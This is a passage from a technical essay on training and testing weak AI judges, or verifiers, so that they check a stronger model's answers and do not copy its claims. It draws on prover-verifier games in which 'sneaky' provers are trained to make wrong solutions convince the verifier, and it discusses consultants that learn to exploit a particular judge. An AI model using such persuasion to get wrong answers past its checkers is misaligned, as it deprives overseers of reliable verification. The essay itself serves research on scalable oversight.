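If deleting the strong model's claim lowers a judge's accuracy, the judge was relying on the claim. Zhang and colleagues used the same test to define a shortcut. They gave small language models hints containing the answer to a hard question, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, and counted a model's reasoning as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it.

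A judge needs a modified criterion, because the strong model's claim is legitimate evidence. In the 90/70 example, a judge that weighs the evidence perfectly is right on 90 questions with the claims and on 70 without them. It is right only with the claim on 27 questions, all of which would count as shortcuts under the unmodified criterion. On another 7, it is wrong with the claim and right without it. A developer should report both the 27 and the 7, since they show how many correct verdicts the judge gains and loses by trusting the strong model.

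The test does not detect a judge that accepts by default. It also requires removing the final answer, which makes the input unlike the judge's training data, and that alone can lower the judge's accuracy.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) avoids part of this problem by adding material instead of deleting it. A judge scores a fixed answer from 0 to 5, either with no history or after seeing a score that supposedly came from an earlier judge. The researchers draw the earlier score at random from those below the acceptance threshold, so it is unrelated to the answer's quality. This tests whether seeing a low score lowers the judge's own score. A version for strong models' claims would also need high scores, because those claims push the judge towards acceptance.

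### Reversing the claim

Reversing the claim directly measures its influence. The experimenter changes only the stated answer, for example from A to B, and keeps the question and reasoning the same. The copying rate is the share of verdicts that follow the reversed claim. It should include only verdicts that agreed with the original claim, because otherwise a judge that had already chosen B would be counted as copying the claim of B. Xu and Gao apply the same restriction when they move a cue.

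The numbers in this table are invented. A judge answers 100 two-option questions after reading the strong model's reasoning and claim, then answers them again with every claim reversed.

| Invented cases | Original claim right | Original claim wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Judge agreed with the original claim | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Agreed, then followed the reversed claim | 41 | 5 | 46 |
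| Agreed, then kept its verdict | 45 | 1 | 46 |

The copying rate is 46 out of 92, or 50 percent. Counting all 100 questions would give 54 percent, because the 8 verdicts that disagreed with the original claim match the reversed one. Some verdicts may also change by chance. If 4 of the 92 change when the experimenter sends the original prompt again, the claim accounts for about 42 of the 46 changes, which lowers the copying rate to about 46 percent of the 92 verdicts.

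This judge was originally 90 percent accurate, the same as if it had copied every claim, but in half of the cases where it had agreed with the claim, it kept its verdict when the claim was reversed. In five of the six cases where it had accepted a wrong claim, reversing the claim corrected the verdict, so the claim probably caused the error. Only removing the claim would show whether the judge could have found the right answer by itself.

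Reversing a claim can make the measured copying rate too low, because the reversed claim contradicts the reasoning above it. If two pages of algebra lead to 12 and the last line gives 15, a judge may detect the mismatch and ignore the last line. In natural conflict cases, the reasoning and the claim usually agree, so the judge has no mismatch to detect.

The developer should report the change in accuracy as well as the copying rate, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it, as Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges did.

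Finally, a high copying rate can be reasonable. The next table applies the tests to three judges from the 90/70 example, assuming they don't detect the contradiction.

| Judge | Accuracy on conflict cases | Accuracy without the claim | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and can't check | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Weighs the claim against its check | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Follows its own check | 70% | 70% | 0% |

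Only removing the claim distinguishes the judge that can't check from the one that can check but sides with a more reliable source.

### Why the judge's reasons are weak evidence

Reading the judge's reasons is less reliable than running these tests, though it would take less work. A judge can describe a check it never carried out, as one did with its table of test cases, and judges seldom mention the labels that sway them.

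Zhang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could spot shortcuts by reading the written reasoning of two small models. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of shortcuts GPT-4o found with the share of its flags that were correct. F1 was between 0.59 and 0.64 on mathematics. On code questions with the solution planted in the prompt, it was 0.38 for one model and 0.22 for the other.

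Their own method tracks when the model settles on its answer and ignores the content of the reasoning. It cuts the reasoning off after each step and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities already are on a few possible answers. Because models that take a shortcut tend to settle early, this method scored 0.75 and 0.71 on the same code questions.

A developer could similarly cut off a judge's assessment before it has examined anything and check whether it already gives its final verdict. This use of the method is untested, and an early verdict wouldn't prove copying, because some answers are obviously wrong. Asking the model directly is less promising. When Zhang and colleagues asked models whether their answers would pass, the replies separated shortcuts from honest reasoning worse than chance in all three mathematics settings.

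### Hiding the claim, or asking for a verdict first

If the tests show harmful copying, a developer can add an independent critic. Adding one led some judges to reject more wrong answers. The other remedies change what the judge reads or what training rewards.

The simplest way to prevent copying is to hide the claim from the judge. This also stops the claim from weakening the gradient that strengthens the judge's own check. But the judge loses the information in the claim, and in the 90/70 example its accuracy falls to 70 percent.

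The developer can recover most of this loss because the claim is still available outside the judge. If the judge favours option B and the strong model claims A, the developer can multiply the odds from the two. In the 90/70 example the result still favours A, as copying would have, but the developer also has a record that the judge disagreed. This calculation assumes that the judge and the strong model make errors independently, and measuring how far their errors overlap requires labelled cases.

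Hiding the strong model's claims works less well when the judge grades single answers, because the judge has to see the answer. The developer can remove the model's arguments for its answer and its stated confidence, but the judge can still learn to accept answers by default.

Alternatively, the judge can answer first and read the claim afterwards. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites research in which this order made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers. No comparable test with AI judges seems to exist, and answering first may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after hearing a consultant even though it had already chosen a statement, and Brown and colleagues' judges often gave up a correct conclusion in favor of a false note. A developer who uses this method should therefore record the first verdict instead of relying on the judge to keep it.

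### Assigning sides at random

A developer who wants the judge to read the strong model's arguments can make the claim useless as a predictor. In the randomised form of consultancy, a coin toss decides which option the model defends. Let *Y* be the right option and *S* the option that the model defends. The coin toss doesn't depend on *Y*, so *S* = A has probability ½ whichever option is right, and Bayes' rule gives

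P(*Y* = A | *S* = A) = (½ × P(*Y* = A)) / ½ = P(*Y* = A).

Knowing which side the model defends does not change the probability that either side is correct. In the toy judge with two features, the initial gradient on the claim falls from 0.4 to 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the gradient on the check stays at 0.04, so only the check can now lower the loss.

This result applies only to the choice of side. The argument for that side can still be informative, because a true answer is often easier to defend. It can also contain a new shortcut. If the strong model writes less fluently when it defends an answer it would not have chosen, the judge can learn to recognise that style without examining the argument.

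Random assignment also doesn't stop a consultant from exploiting the judge. Arnesen and colleagues assigned sides randomly, trained their consultant to persuade one judge, and then tested it on another, an untrained GPT-4o. Across stages of training, the consultant's success with the two judges correlated at only 0.51, compared with 0.98 for models trained to debate. They suggest that the consultant had learned features that persuaded only the judge it trained against. Training the consultant also didn't make the judge any more accurate.

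In deployment, the strong model chooses its own side and is right more than half the time. A judge trained with random sides will therefore give its claims too little credit. The developer can correct for this by multiplying odds in the same way as for a judge that never saw the claim.

### Giving conflict cases more weight

Random assignment requires new arguments, but a developer with existing data can repeat the conflict cases or increase their weight in the loss. If a fraction *p* of the claims are right, a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*) on each conflict case gives the conflict cases the same total weight as the rest. In the 90/70 example the weight is 9, so the 10 conflict cases count as much as the other 90, and the best rule is to follow the check. If the weight is too large, such as 18, the claim is wrong in two-thirds of the weighted data and training rewards a judge for voting against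 it.

Stated confidence can upset this balance. The earlier model states 96 percent confidence on 500 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and 60 percent on 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. If every wrong answer has a weight of 9, correct answers make up 480/(480 + 180) = 73 percent of the weight in the confident group and 60/(60 + 360) = 14 percent in the doubtful group. A judge that accepts the confident answers and rejects the rest is right on 78 percent of the weighted data. A judge that checks the answers is right on only 70 percent, so training would favour the judge that reads the confidence.

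To prevent this, the developer has to balance each confidence level separately, with weights of 24 and 1.5. The same problem can arise with tone, length or any other feature that predicts correctness, and the developer can balance only the features they have thought of.

Heavy weights also reduce the amount of usable data. The effective number of examples is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each example. For 1,000 questions, with 100 conflict cases at a weight of 9 and the rest at a weight of 1, this is 1,800²/9,000, or 360. If the strong model is right 99 percent of the time, only 10 of the questions are conflict cases, each with a weight of 99, and the effective number falls to about 40.

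All of this depends on having correct labels for the cases the strong model gets wrong. If a label contains the same error as the model's claim, the claim appears to be right, so the case gets no extra weight.

### Training against provers that try to fool the judge

When natural errors are scarce, a developer can produce wrong answers on purpose. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two small networks against each other. They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the correct answer was no.

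In one task, an image of 100 red and blue squares contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to identify the colour of the plus. It could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it a message about where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and then either trained the prover further or optimised the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true case and rejected at least 99 percent of the false ones. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover also accepted every true case, but it rejected none of the false ones. (The tables call these rejection figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have a precision of zero. The captions call them specificity, which fits.)

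The cooperative verifier is a small-scale example of learned copying. It was trained with a prover whose goal was always to help it reach the right answer, so it didn't need to learn to check the prover's messages. A judge has more reason to check a strong model that is right 90 percent of the time, though perhaps not much more.

Anil and colleagues also warn that a verifier can score well by detecting a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to reveal which ones are false, so they tested the frozen verifier against a prover that could keep changing its messages. The same test would suit a language-model judge.

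Their theory shows why the order of moves matters. If the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which a good proof can always convince the verifier and a false one never can. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer.

Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. In each round, they trained a small verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a claim of correctness in a solution didn't help predict whether it was right. They then trained a larger prover in two roles, rewarding it as a helpful prover for right solutions that convinced the verifier and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They trained the next round's verifier on a mixture that included these new solutions.

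To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the steps until the attack succeeded. The number rose over the rounds. When the verifier had used a hundredth of the prover's training compute, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. At a thousandth, two of the three attacks still worked until the fifth round. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, while a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The method may need a moderate gap between the models, though they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause at either extreme.

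The reward mattered too. One version prioritized giving a right or wrong answer, as the role required, over being convincing. With this version, successful attacks did not consistently take longer in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check them.

The helpful prover ended up less accurate than a model trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this by having one model solve the problem and another, the "translator", turn its answer into a proof that the verifier can check. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

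Other recent work is less encouraging for weak judges. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a generator and a judge against each other. It reports that larger judges consistently learned better rewards, and that on some tasks the judge had to be substantially larger than the generator for the method to match training on verifiable rewards. Training was also unstable on a task about research grants.

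### Training against particular biases

Misleading cues can still sway a model that has had general training as a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found severe biases in most of the judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the specialised reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Several methods therefore target known weaknesses.

*CompassVerifier* (2025) builds training data from judges' mistakes. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled samples and recorded why judges had failed on them. The developers then turned groups of similar failures into templates for new examples. One target is the fluent answer with a conceptual error, which judges tend to penalise too lightly. A strong model will often make this kind of error, so it seems a better target than an added citation or an emotional tone.

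*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares three ways to reduce a judge's bias: a warning about the bias before the judge decides, feedback from a separately trained critic, and feedback the judge writes for itself before deciding again. Its test of confidence bias pairs a wrong answer in assertive language with a right answer in hesitant language. A judge that always chose the hesitant answer would pass every time, so training on such pairs could teach a judge to distrust confidence instead of trusting it. Including an equal number of pairs with the styles swapped would prevent this.

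*Checking the Checkers* notes that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A judge that learns to ignore invented authorities may still trust a confident derivation.

### Tasks that force a check

Another approach is to ask the judge a question that the claim doesn't answer. Trattner distinguishes copyable tasks, which a person can complete correctly by repeating an assistant's correct verdict, from check-requiring tasks, which a person can complete only by examining the evidence, even when the verdict is right.

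In his example, someone claims that a sports drink improves the performance of people who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial was in trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient. A person asked whether the evidence supports the claim can answer correctly by repeating the assistant. In a "flip task", the assistant's verdict doesn't contain the answer, because the person has to say which change to the trial would alter the conclusion: running it on people who don't exercise, using younger athletes, or extending it from eight weeks to ten.

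Trattner's theory is about how people learn, and he has tested it only by simulation. Simulated people check every claim in the flip task. In the copyable task, they check 16 percent of claims with an assistant they believe is always right, 40 percent if they are told it sometimes errs, and 57 percent if it does err. He stresses that these figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about people. They are even less of a guide to AI judges, because in the theory people check when they doubt the assistant, while a trained judge checks if training has rewarded checking.

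The distinction between tasks is still useful for designing that reward. Instead of accepting or rejecting the proof with the hidden division by zero, the judge could be required to name the first faulty step or choose the extra assumption that would repair it. The strong model's assertion that the proof is complete wouldn't help with either task. Outputs based on checking would then receive more reward than outputs based on copying, so reinforcement learning could favor checking. Balcan and colleagues similarly define a verifier as having to identify the first faulty step as well as reject the reasoning.

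These tasks can also have shortcuts, such as the one that let Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges name the faulty step without checking. A flip question presupposes the right verdict. Trattner points out that someone who has just read a correct verdict can accept it and look only for the deciding feature. Someone also has to write the questions and know the answers.

### Artificial errors and natural ones

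Sneaky provers, randomly assigned sides and edited solutions all produce deliberate errors. A judge trained on those errors may miss the mistakes that the strong model makes when it is trained to be right.

Planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. Xu and Gao's first comparison did not separate this effect from differences between tasks, so they ran another within a single domain, on 468 failed runs by AI agents. One classifier saw the words of each turn, and the other saw only its structure, such as its length and position. The word classifier located 64 percent of planted errors, and the structure classifier located 45 percent. On natural errors, the word classifier had no advantage, locating 58 percent while the structure classifier located 63 percent. The wording of planted errors thus contained a clue that natural errors lacked, and a judge trained on planted errors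 could learn to rely on it.

Assigned wrong answers may also be easier to reject. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no special training, accepted them in 12 of 198 runs. When the prompt told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 of 198. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge accepted about 42 percent of the wrong programs that its strong model had proposed as correct. The tasks and models differ too much for this gap to prove that assigned errors are easier to reject, but a low acceptance rate on assigned errors does not guarantee a low rate on natural ones.

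Making the artificial errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted mistakes in multiplication. The planted mistakes covered nearly all the errors in 100 of the model's own flawed solutions, but the models still failed to learn to correct themselves. Correcting one's own work differs from judging another model's, so this result suggests a risk for judges but doesn't establish it.

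Kirchner and colleagues tested a variant of their method in which the prover had no assigned role and learned only to maximise the verifier's score. The wrong solutions in the verifier's training data therefore came from ordinary optimisation against it, not from an instruction to deceive. Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to exploit in this way, but only sometimes became more resistant to sneaky provers.

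The safest source of training errors is therefore the strong model's own recent work, which *$V_1$* uses at every step. If there are too few of these natural errors to train on, a developer can train the judge on artificial ones and keep the natural ones for testing. With 100 natural errors, the judge's measured catch rate has a margin of error of at most about 10 points. That is precise enough to identify a judge that catches 90 percent of artificial errors but only half of natural ones.
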